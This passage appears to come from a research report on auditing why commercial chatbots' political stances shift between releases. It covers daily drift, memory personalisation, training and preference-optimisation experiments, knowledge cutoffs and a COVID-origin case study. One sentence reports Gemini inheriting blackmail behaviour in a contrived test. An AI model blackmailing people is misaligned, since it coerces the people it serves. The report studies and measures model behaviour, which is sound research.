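The third change, in Opus 5, was visible only in the judgements. On 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September, its judgements of all four administrations moved toward neutral at both effort settings. At the High setting, it scored 8% of the actions as zero, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. At the Max setting, it scored 14% as zero, compared with 2.5% on those other days. Words of doubt such as "uncertain" or "contested" appeared in twice as many comments. Because both settings changed on the same days, the cause was probably something they shared.

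The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev kept questioning Opus 5, which returned to its usual scores for the rest of the month. Because he had chosen the five days by looking at the data, he instead compared all nine days before the release with the remaining 21. Eleven of twelve measures still differed significantly at the 5% level.

The cause is unknown. Vasilyev checked Opus 5's published system prompt on 25 October and found only one version, dated 24 July, so there is no documented change to it during the study. Anthropic might have been trying out Opus 5.5 under the old name, which would explain why the episode ended when it did. But Opus's answers still gave its cutoff as May 2026, the date listed for Opus 5 in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, while Opus 5.5 has a cutoff of June. An auditor could test this explanation by giving Opus 5.5 the same prompts.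 If it scores about as strongly as Opus 5 normally does, an early trial is unlikely.

Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps describe another possible cause. On 16 September the company announced that it was gradually merging ordinary chat with Cowork, its product for longer tasks. The change could have affected both Claude models, but Opus's answers had already shifted the day before, and the notes list no reversal that would explain why they later returned to normal. The two episodes overlapped only on 18, 19 and 21 September. On 20 September Sonnet's answers were unusual but Opus's were not, so a single cause would have had to affect the two models on different days.

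A fault also affected Opus 5 and other models on the night the Opus episode ended. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records 80 minutes of errors early on 22 September, Universal Time. The repair might have ended the episode by accident, but the report mentions only failed requests, not changes in the content of answers.

The Opus episode is the most troubling of the three for an audit of releases. A researcher who tested Opus 5 on 21 September and Opus 5.5 a day later might have concluded that the new release took stronger positions, although the older model was about to do the same. Collecting answers from each model over several days, including some from the old model after the new one appears, would guard against this mistake.

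### How far the three episodes can be trusted

Vasilyev found all three changes by looking back over 30 days of data on five configurations and several measures, so some apparent changes could have arisen by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Mistral, because on five of eight measures the daily values after the switch were either all higher or all lower than those before it. If the days were interchangeable, the probability of this for any one measure would be about 1 in 73 million. The evidence for Sonnet and Opus is weaker because they had few unusual days and later returned to normal. Smaller changes may have gone unnoticed.

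Each set of items had only one prompt, in English, so the same changes might look larger or smaller with other wording. Few people ask a chatbot to score 40 presidential actions in one message, and a half-point drop in confidence might appear in an ordinary answer as one added "arguably", or not at all. Opus 5 also helped to choose both the actions and the reforms, so the lists may reflect what that model tends to rate as important.

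The data also cannot show how many users the two Claude changes affected. Developers often release a change to a fraction of accounts first. On 28 September, Sonnet reported January at one time of day and August at another, so one user could apparently get different configurations within hours. Running the same prompts from several accounts would show whether a change was general.

### Answers that depend on the account

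Answers can differ between accounts even when the model and the instructions are the same, because chatbots store information about their users. Columbia Journalism Review noted that no study had directly tested how this personalisation affects the way chatbots present news. Princeton researchers then examined its effect on answers to election questions just before the US midterm elections.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. From 31 October to 3 November, a browser extension sent questions from these accounts, including how the tariffs had affected the country and whom to vote for. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring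 the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of which ones had used memory.

Because ChatGPT varies its answers anyway, the researchers subtracted this variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between two answers without memory

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect was strongest for questions about the news.

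Individual answers could differ much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on. Most of the difference seems to be in emphasis. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab item, also quotes the finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

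The researchers say these preliminary numbers may change. Switching memory off doesn't make accounts identical, because the model often still has access to the user's name, approximate location and usage data. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of memory and may understate the total effect of personalisation.

Even an effect this small can distort a comparison of releases. If an auditor tested the old release from Democrats' accounts and the new one from Republicans', personalisation alone would move the average about 0.2 standard deviations to the right. With equal numbers of accounts from both parties, the shifts would cancel. But a new release could then personalise its answers twice as strongly without changing the average, so the auditor also has to compare how much answers vary between users.

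Keeping the same accounts is not enough, because the memories stored in them change. Garimella examined donated ChatGPT histories in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* and found 12,112 distinct memories among 766 users. ChatGPT writes these memories from what users type. Repeatedly asking about abortion in one account may therefore lead ChatGPT to record that the user is interested in abortion, which may affect later answers.

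Developers also change how memory works. On 25 August 2026, a month after releasing Opus 5 and four weeks before Opus 5.5, Anthropic introduced a setting that keeps sensitive topics such as beliefs out of Claude's memory unless the user allows them. This change alone could have altered the answers a user received to political questions between the two releases.

Temporary chats, which Vasilyev used, avoid most of these problems but do not show what a regular user sees. An auditor can test that with accounts built for the purpose. According to CyberScoop, the nonprofit States United tested Google's AI answers to election questions in a private browsing window and from accounts with a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. To compare releases this way, the auditor would save each account's memories and settings before the first round and restore them before the second.

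## Training experiments that change one ingredient at a time

Researchers who train small models can fill in the cells of the data-and-tuning table that an auditor of commercial releases cannot see. They can train copies of one base model on different example answers and keep everything else the same, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the examples. They can also change the pretraining text and keep the post-training fixed.

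### One base model, two sets of example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' stances through post-training. They began with two base models from Meta's Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (4 and 8 billion). Their test questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. After removing purely factual questions, they kept 550, with 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

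At regular intervals during training, the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and had it answer every question five times. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Averaging these classifications gives each stance a share between 0 and 1. In a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

They defined two measures for each stance:

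drift magnitude = share at the end of a training phase − share at the start

drift time = steps until the share is within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value / total steps

For example, if the neutral share rose from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude would be 0.38. If the share came close to its peak after a tenth of the training, the drift time would be 0.1.

The researchers took the example answers from two popular public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and they used about 256,000 of those in English. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a model generated, and they used about 47,000. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it political positions.

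Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration by 0.38. Training the same base model on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share (+0.01) but raised support by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16. With only 50 questions on a topic, a share can be off by as much as 0.14 in either direction. The 0.38 change clearly exceeds that margin, but the 0.15 change is less certain.

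The neutral share's drift time on WildChat was 0.09. The paper's settings imply roughly 6,000 training steps, with a checkpoint every 500. The shift was therefore almost complete at about the first checkpoint, after some 64,000 conversations, and may have happened sooner.

To find out where the models' stances came from, Bhatia and colleagues classified the stances of the items in each dataset that resembled their test questions. In WildChat 72% of these items were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive. The models had moved toward the most common stance in their training examples, and the pattern was similar on the other topics.

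Two releases built on the same base model could therefore answer immigration questions differently just because the developer replaced one general-purpose set of training examples with another. The developer need not have added new facts about immigration or decided how to handle the subject.

### When preference training changes a stance

After training models on examples, Bhatia and colleagues continued with preference training and compared three algorithms for it. They used two standard public datasets, each with about 61,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

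Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard method with a separate scoring model, plus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the scoring model. It gives each answer the score

s = β × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

and inserts the scores of both answers into the usual formula for the probability that raters prefer one to the other. The researchers set β to 0.1. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the scores differ by 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the formula predicts a 53% chance that raters choose the preferred answer. That is still far from certainty, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the comparison with the starting model and aims for a fixed gap between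 the two answers' average probabilities per token.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data causes "minimal to no" drift in stance, but their figures are less clear-cut. On climate change, support rose by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO, both larger increases than Alpaca had produced on immigration. The neutral share fell in all nine combinations of algorithm and topic in their main table, by 0.05 to 0.24, which is enough to register in an audit looking for five-point shifts. These results are not independent, because the questions were the same for all three algorithms, but they suggest that ordinary preference training can make a model somewhat more likely to take sides.

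These shifts were still mostly smaller than those from WildChat, partly because the preferred and rejected answers in most of the datasets' pairs took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, making one more likely and the other less likely should do little to change the model's position.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset in which the answers did differ in stance. They had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then ran one version of the training with the supportive answer always preferred and another with the opposing answer always preferred. The table shows how much the rewarded stance gained in Llama-3-3B after its training on WildChat.

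| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

With the same preference data, DPO could make a neutral model partisan, while PPO left it almost unchanged. A developer who switched algorithms between releases could therefore change the model's stances without changing the data.

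The reasons for these differences are less certain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to the algorithms' formulas, such as PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. But they also followed common practice for each method, which meant training with DPO at a learning rate 20 times as high as with the other two. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so the higher rate may explain some of DPO's larger effect.

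They also argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours but only partly instils one it doesn't favour. The immigration results fit this claim, but on abortion and the death penalty, DPO moved the model further toward opposition than toward support.

PPO's apparently small effect also depended on the earlier examples. When the model had first trained on Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The paper prints the same magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B, probably through a copying error, so it is unclear which model they belong to. Either way, the effect of preference training can depend heavily on the example answers the model trained on first, so an auditor who knew only that a developer had "updated its preference data" could not predict how far the answers would move.

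### One company's tuning in another company's data

The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned to be cautious on contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. Since 72% of all the WildChat conversations on these topics were neutral, refusals made up about 45% of the total. Llama and Qwen models trained on WildChat became more neutral too.

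OpenAI's policy on immigration had reached Meta's and Alibaba's base models through a public dataset. Neither the two companies nor the researchers had decided to handle the topic this way. The supportive answers in Alpaca came from text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, so comparing the two datasets partly means comparing two OpenAI models, although the datasets' prompts also differ.

This blurs the distinction between new data and policy tuning. Suppose one developer decides that its chatbot should stay neutral on fluoridation. Users publish their conversations, and a second developer includes them in its example answers. The second developer's next release also becomes neutral. The cause of that change is new data, but the data reflects the first developer's policy. An auditor who saw the two chatbots change a few months apart might conclude that the evidence on fluoride had shifted.

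The same can happen within a company, since developers use their older models to write training data for newer ones. Removing the unwanted answers from that data may not prevent this. In a 2026 post on why such filters fail, Google DeepMind reports that deleting examples with an undesirable trait from Gemini's example data "works surprisingly poorly". The post examines three traits it calls hereditary: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test. None of these is a political stance, but if a developer deleted every refusal about immigration from an older model's conversations, a new model trained on the rest might still refuse.

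Political lean can also drift unintentionally when models repeatedly train on other models' text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators in five proportions. They trained a small base model on the tweets, had it write new ones, and added these to a pool with fresh human tweets. They then trained a new base model on a sample from the pool, and continued this way for 20 generations.

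Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections of tweets both became more moderate, because neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. A moderately left-wing collection moved further left, while a moderately right-wing one ended up on the left. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and nobody removed bad output between generations as a developer would, so a commercial model could easily drift in a different direction. But the experiment shows that steady movement over several releases needn't reflect a series of decisions or any trend in what people write.

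### Changing the pretraining text

The strongest experiment on pretraining data concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections of Chinese documents. The first contained government-scripted news articles. The second contained articles from state-controlled media that were not government-scripted, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date. The third was a random sample of Chinese web pages that excluded both kinds of article. Every version then received the same standard post-training in English.

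The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of the model without the extra pretraining. After extra pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree.

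The comparison between scripted and unscripted articles is the most useful for attribution because both collections covered the same topics over the same period, whereas models trained on text up to different dates would differ in the events they had read about. The extra effect of the scripted articles must therefore come mainly from how they presented the news. New data caused this change in answers, but the change is not an evidence update.

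For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted articles called China a socialist state with a hybrid political system, and the version trained on the same number of scripted articles called it a democracy.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which share some written characters and therefore some tokens with Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. This suggests that when auditors find that a new release's answers changed mainly in one language, new text in that language is a more likely cause than a general policy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a developer could also have added example answers in only one language.

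The experiment probably exaggerates what a small amount of text does in ordinary training. The scripted articles were the only text added, and they came last in training. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large open collection of web text, overlapped substantially with state-coordinated media, a category that includes the scripted articles. Among documents that mentioned political institutions and leaders, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. The measure also counts how often one answer is more favourable than another, not by how much, so an 80% result could come from many slight differences or from large ones.

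Researchers can also compare existing models with the text they were trained on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* does this for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open model families trained on different collections. The researchers classified samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each training dataset. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in Olmo 3's example answers. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents had a clear lean.

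They then measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, in both the data and the models. For the data, the score on an issue was

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A model's stance was its average position over 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, each answered 2,160 times. On average, the stances of a model and its training data had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining data, and reached 0.96 after training on example answers.

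These figures are weak evidence that a model's own training data caused its stances, because the datasets were very similar to one another. The pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with its own collection, and that collection correlates at 0.96 with another, then mathematically the model's stances must correlate at 0.71 or higher with the other collection, even if the model was not trained on any of it. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues.

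A correlation is also poorly suited to studying changes between releases, because it measures the pattern across issues and is unaffected by the overall strength of the stances. If every stance in a new release were half as strong as before, the correlation between those stances and the training data would stay the same.

### A deliberate change of policy

In most of these experiments, the shifts in stance were side effects of training on general examples or a particular mix of text. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, however, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out to make a model treat opposing political sides alike, for instance by criticising socialism and capitalism with equal vigour when a user asks for criticism.

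They trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewarded direct and substantive help. For the other half, Gemini first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and then gave the highest marks to answers that fell midway between the two. It also scored these answers for helpfulness, and the reward was the product of the two scores:

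reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the scores are multiplied, an evasive answer gets a low combined score even if it is perfectly balanced. Otherwise, the model could have scored well by refusing every political request.

Phan and colleagues asked the model for positive and negative texts on 50 pairs of opposing topics and used GPT-5.5 as the judge. Sentiment consistency, which measures how evenly the model frames the two sides, rose from 21% to 62%. Helpfulness consistency rose from 52% to 95%, higher than any commercial model they tested. The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the judge scores each answer separately, so a model that helps one side fully and refuses the other would score about the same as a model that half-helps both. On a separate test by Anthropic, which does compare the help given to each side, the trained model improved from 82% to 98%.

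The changes extended to questions unlike those in the training. Before the training, the model's choices between hypothetical outcomes implied that it valued the lives of every non-white group less than those of white people. Afterwards, the implied values were much closer to equal. Its choices between US policies also became somewhat more centrist, although the training had targeted its framing and not its positions. An auditor who saw these answers change together might suspect a new base model, when the cause was a short round of training on a narrow set of prompts.

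A system prompt with a similar aim had a different effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness fell at about the same rate. If this difference held generally, an auditor could use the two scores together to tell new instructions from new training. The comparison is only weak evidence, because the models differed as well as the methods.

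Two releases from one developer can also differ substantially on these measures. In the researchers' own results, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47% on sentiment consistency and 88% on helpfulness, while Grok 4.3 scored 25% and 72%. Unlike the change in Qwen3-14B, this difference has no known cause. It may not reflect a change of policy, since "Fast" models are a separate product line.

"Balanced" in this experiment means midway between two answers that Gemini wrote. If Gemini's left-leaning answer is mild and its right-leaning answer is extreme, the midpoint will lie to the right, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit this skew. They checked the answers of several models before choosing Gemini. Google's tuning can still influence Qwen, even though Qwen's training examples contain no Gemini answers, because Gemini determines which of Qwen's answers earn a reward.

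### From small open models to commercial releases

The models in these experiments had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and went through one or two stages of post-training. Leading models go through more stages of training, with far more data. The experiments show that a particular change in training can alter a model's answers, but not that it did so in a particular release.

The size of an effect can vary greatly even between small models. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to reward opposition to immigration, opposition rose by 0.46 in Llama-3-3B but by only 0.16 in Qwen3-4B, although both models had the same preference data, algorithm and earlier training on WildChat. On climate change, opposition rose by 0.57 in Llama and 0.08 in Qwen. The gains in support for immigration were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.56. Because effects can differ this much between models with 3 billion and 4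 billion parameters, an auditor has no basis for applying these numbers to GPT-6 Astra.

General patterns may carry over better. One test of this is a 2026 Google DeepMind post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them only on the example answers that Google uses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then compared the resulting models with the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other training.

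The two versions behaved very similarly in tests covering refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, ethical dilemmas, cheating on programming tasks, and responses to 50,000 real user prompts. The result surprised the researchers, and it agrees with the finding in *Value Drifts* that most of the effect comes from the example answers.

The tests did not include stances on contested questions, and the researchers warn against assuming that other companies' models behave the same way. The results could also be read differently, because Google's example data includes answers that models generated. If some of those answers came from earlier Gemini models that had been through the full training, the examples could pass on the effects of that training. The later stages would then seem unimportant in the new model because it had already picked up their effects from the examples.

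For pretraining data, the evidence from commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if Chinese state media had influenced these models, they would answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of unlabelled GPT-3.5 answers, translated into one language, and chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time.

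The pattern persists in newer models. Good Authority, a political science publication, reports an audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's media, the more often answers in its language favoured those in power. Messing, a co-author of the state media study, also found that current models complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media more often than models from 2023 and 2024 did. That suggests newer models have retained more of this text, either because they were trained on more copies or because they are larger.

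Neither result isolates state media as the cause. People who write in Chinese may describe China more favourably for other reasons, and developers may tune their models differently in different languages. Model size may also matter, since in the original audit the Chinese answer was the more favourable one 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% of the time for the larger Claude Opus.

None of these experiments varied both the pretraining text and the post-training, so they cannot show how the two interact. Waight and colleagues used only one kind of post-training, and a model tuned to stay neutral might have hidden much of the effect of the scripted articles. The Gemini comparison shows that a developer can build and test partly trained versions of a leading model. Asking those versions a set of contested questions would show which stances came from the example answers and which from later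 training.

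## Testing whether an answer followed new evidence

Even when new text has changed a model's answers, an auditor can call the change an evidence update only after establishing what the public evidence was and when it changed. Comparing the answers doesn't show this, so the auditor needs an outside record of the evidence.

### Records of the evidence

For medical questions, the most detailed record is the systematic review, in which researchers collect the studies on a question, judge their quality and draw a conclusion. The Cochrane Collaboration updates many of its reviews as new studies appear. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The conclusion had changed for 512 of them, most often from "not enough information" to a clear verdict. In 2011, for example, Cochrane's reviewers wanted better studies before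 judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the drugs may help, although the benefit may be small and the drugs increase bacterial resistance.

Vladika and colleagues recorded the 2019 conclusion as "supported", but someone more worried about resistance could read it as a reason not to prescribe. Reviews are also published after the studies they cover. If a model's answer reflects a large trial published a year before the review, an auditor who relies on the review's date will think the answer changed too early.

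Official assessments, such as clinical guidelines and intelligence reports, have a date and a named author, but official bodies disagree with one another, and their conclusions can reflect costs or politics as well as evidence. Expert surveys can cover questions that no review addresses, but they record opinions, which can shift between surveys because different people replied. People also dispute who counts as an expert. A survey of dentists and a survey of toxicologists might give different results on fluoride in the same month.

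Resolved forecasts have the clearest dates, because the predicted event either happened or didn't. But governments revise their economic figures, so a forecast can be right by the first published number and wrong by a later one. Forecasts also can't settle every part of a dispute. They can show whether prices rose after a tariff, but not whether the tariff was worth it.

It is safer for the auditor to choose a record before looking at the models' answers, because afterward it is easy to pick the one that matches the change.

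### Models that differ in their cutoff

The most direct test is to train several models the same way on text up to different dates, then ask them all the same question. Researchers have built several such series. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of similarly sized models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024.

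Yan and colleagues made new example answers from each year's documents, so both the pretraining text and the post-training examples change with the cutoff. For ChronoGPT, He and colleagues used the same examples for every model, filtered to exclude anything that depended on knowledge from after 1999. A difference between two ChronoGPT models should therefore come from the pretraining text or from chance in training. This is close to combining new pretraining text with old post-training examples, which outsiders cannot do for commercial releases.

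Researchers have used these models for financial and economic forecasting, but no one appears to have published results from asking them contested questions. The forecasting results suggest that such a test would be hard to interpret.

To check that no later text had leaked into training, He and colleagues had each model complete a list of US presidents. No model gave a correct answer for an election after its cutoff. But the models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2014 named Barack Obama as the winner in 2008, and every later model named George W. Bush, although the evidence about that election had not changed. An auditor who compared only the 2014 and 2015 models would have seen the answer change with the cutoff and might have looked for a reason in the news of 2015. Testing several models on each side of the date, and several training runs for each cutoff, would help rule out such accidents.

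Models can also answer correctly about events they have never read about. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. They measured how often a model rated a strong-growth quarter above a weak-growth one, so guessing would score 0.5. Models that had no information about the outcome still scored up to 0.64, because their general expectations about dates and eras happened to fit. A model that has read about an event should therefore be compared with one that hasn't, using the same questions.

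Arunkumar and colleagues compared five small models' scores on events before and after each model's cutoff. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every uncertainty range included zero. If models this small barely retain economic growth figures, they may not retain a new fluoride study either. A stable answer from them would be weak evidence of whether a larger model would change its answer.

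Yan and colleagues also tested PIT, a series of similar design with models about three times as large, at 4 billion parameters. Matched models are harder to find at larger sizes. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text published before 1930. They acknowledge that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff. If the two models disagree on a moral question, the cause could be a century of text, the difference in size, or the difference in post-training.

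Comparing cutoffs across developers doesn't work well either. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several commercial models rated the same company earnings calls. Ratings from an OpenAI model and a Mistral model with the same cutoff had a correlation of 0.62. Their average correlation with ratings from a Google model whose cutoff was fifteen months later was also 0.62.

### When a model's knowledge really ends

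For commercial releases, an auditor has to start from the cutoff that the developer states, which can be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what a model has learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and calculated each model's perplexity on them:

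perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each actual token. Low perplexity means the text is familiar, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in 2019. Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for such gaps. New crawls of the web contain many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. The training data for a new release can therefore include a recent correction but consist mostly of text that predates it.

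This method requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for event dates after which the answers got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches only the second drop. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the only drop was in September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff was in mid-2024.

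A low score on this test can result from policy tuning rather than a lack of data. A model trained to decline questions about recent events scores lower even if the relevant text was in its training data. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the middle period. Pęzik and colleagues counted refusals separately, but we can't tell from the counts whether the model lacked the knowledge or had learned not to use it.

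Models' knowledge of slowly changing evidence may have no clear cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested models on 721 differences between old and new versions of clinical guidelines. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the stated cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text.

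An effective cutoff is most useful for ruling out new evidence as the reason an answer changed. If a fluoride trial appeared after the new release's effective cutoff, training on it is unlikely to have changed the answer. A trial that appeared earlier could have changed the answer, but so could something else. The cutoff also has to apply to the topic in question. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of the open model OLMo 2 and found that its US central bank documents ended in November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. For fluoride, the auditor could test directly whether each release has learned about the trial by asking it what the trial measured and found.

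### Giving an older model the new evidence

An auditor can also add the new evidence to an older model's prompt and check whether that model's answers then match the newer model's. Suppose the old release supports fluoridation in 60% of its answers and the new one in 48%. If the old release drops to 49% when given a summary of a new trial, the trial seems to explain the change.

But the old release may defer to whatever text it receives. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or online platform rules had been reversed. Four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97–100% of trials. When given outdated documents, Llama abandoned 30% of the answers it had previously got right and Qwen abandoned 37%, even without being told to trust the document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical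 answers after reading a single outdated document.

The models' answers also depended little on whether a document still applied. Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the same guidance with two different dates for the question, one before the guidance was replaced and one after. The date alone made little difference. But when the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen switched to the current answer in all 50 cases.

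The fluoride test therefore needs a control document. The auditor could give the old release a campaign leaflet of the same length that reaches the trial's conclusion but contains no new measurements. If support also falls to about 49%, the model is following the text's conclusion regardless of the evidence. If support stays near 60%, the trial's findings probably matter. A third document that reports equally strong findings in favour of fluoridation would show whether the model responds to evidence in both directions.

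When a model doesn't reach the newer answer, the reason is also hard to determine, because the model may have recognised the new evidence without fully applying it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old medical recommendation together with the evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 78%. In tests of a small Qwen model, outdated content remained in 11% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3% when the guideline had added a new one. This problem may be especially common on contested questions, where new evidence often changes how confident people should be without reversing the conclusion.

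Even with good controls, the test shows only that the evidence is enough to change the older model's answer. The newer model may have reached the same answer for another reason. These studies also used questions with an official correct answer. No published study appears to have given an older release new evidence to explain a later release's answer to a contested question.

### The origin of COVID-19

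On 25 January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said that the COVID-19 pandemic more likely had a research-related origin than a natural one. The CIA had low confidence in this judgement, which suggests that the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory" (CP24, 2025). Earlier reports were split between the two origins. By February 2023 the US Department of Energy had also moved toward a laboratory origin, again with low confidence and reportedly because of unpublished intelligence.

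Officials told CBS News that the CIA's assessment used the same data as before and that there was no "smoking gun". The agency had weighed the existing evidence differently, so the assessment changed the public record of what the CIA thought but not the public evidence about the virus itself.

An auditor should therefore ask the model both what the CIA's assessment is and where the virus came from. The first answer should change once the model has learned about the announcement. The second has much less reason to change, although the model could reasonably give some weight to the agency's new opinion. The table shows what to expect under each cause.

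| Cause | Releases trained on text up to late 2024 | Releases trained on text well into 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence update | Do not know the CIA's new view; call the origin unresolved | Report the new view and its low confidence; still call the origin unresolved, perhaps leaning slightly more toward a laboratory |
| New data without new findings | Reflect the balance of earlier articles | Lean toward whatever the added pages repeat most, perhaps without mentioning low confidence |
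| Policy tuning | May start or stop giving a verdict at any release or prompt change | May do the same, and treat other disputed questions similarly, whether or not they know the CIA's view |

Checking whether an answer mentions the CIA's low confidence is useful because much of the coverage left it out. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback rated as misleading a Daily Mail headline that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". If a release repeats the headline's claim, its answer reflects the new text but misreports the assessment.

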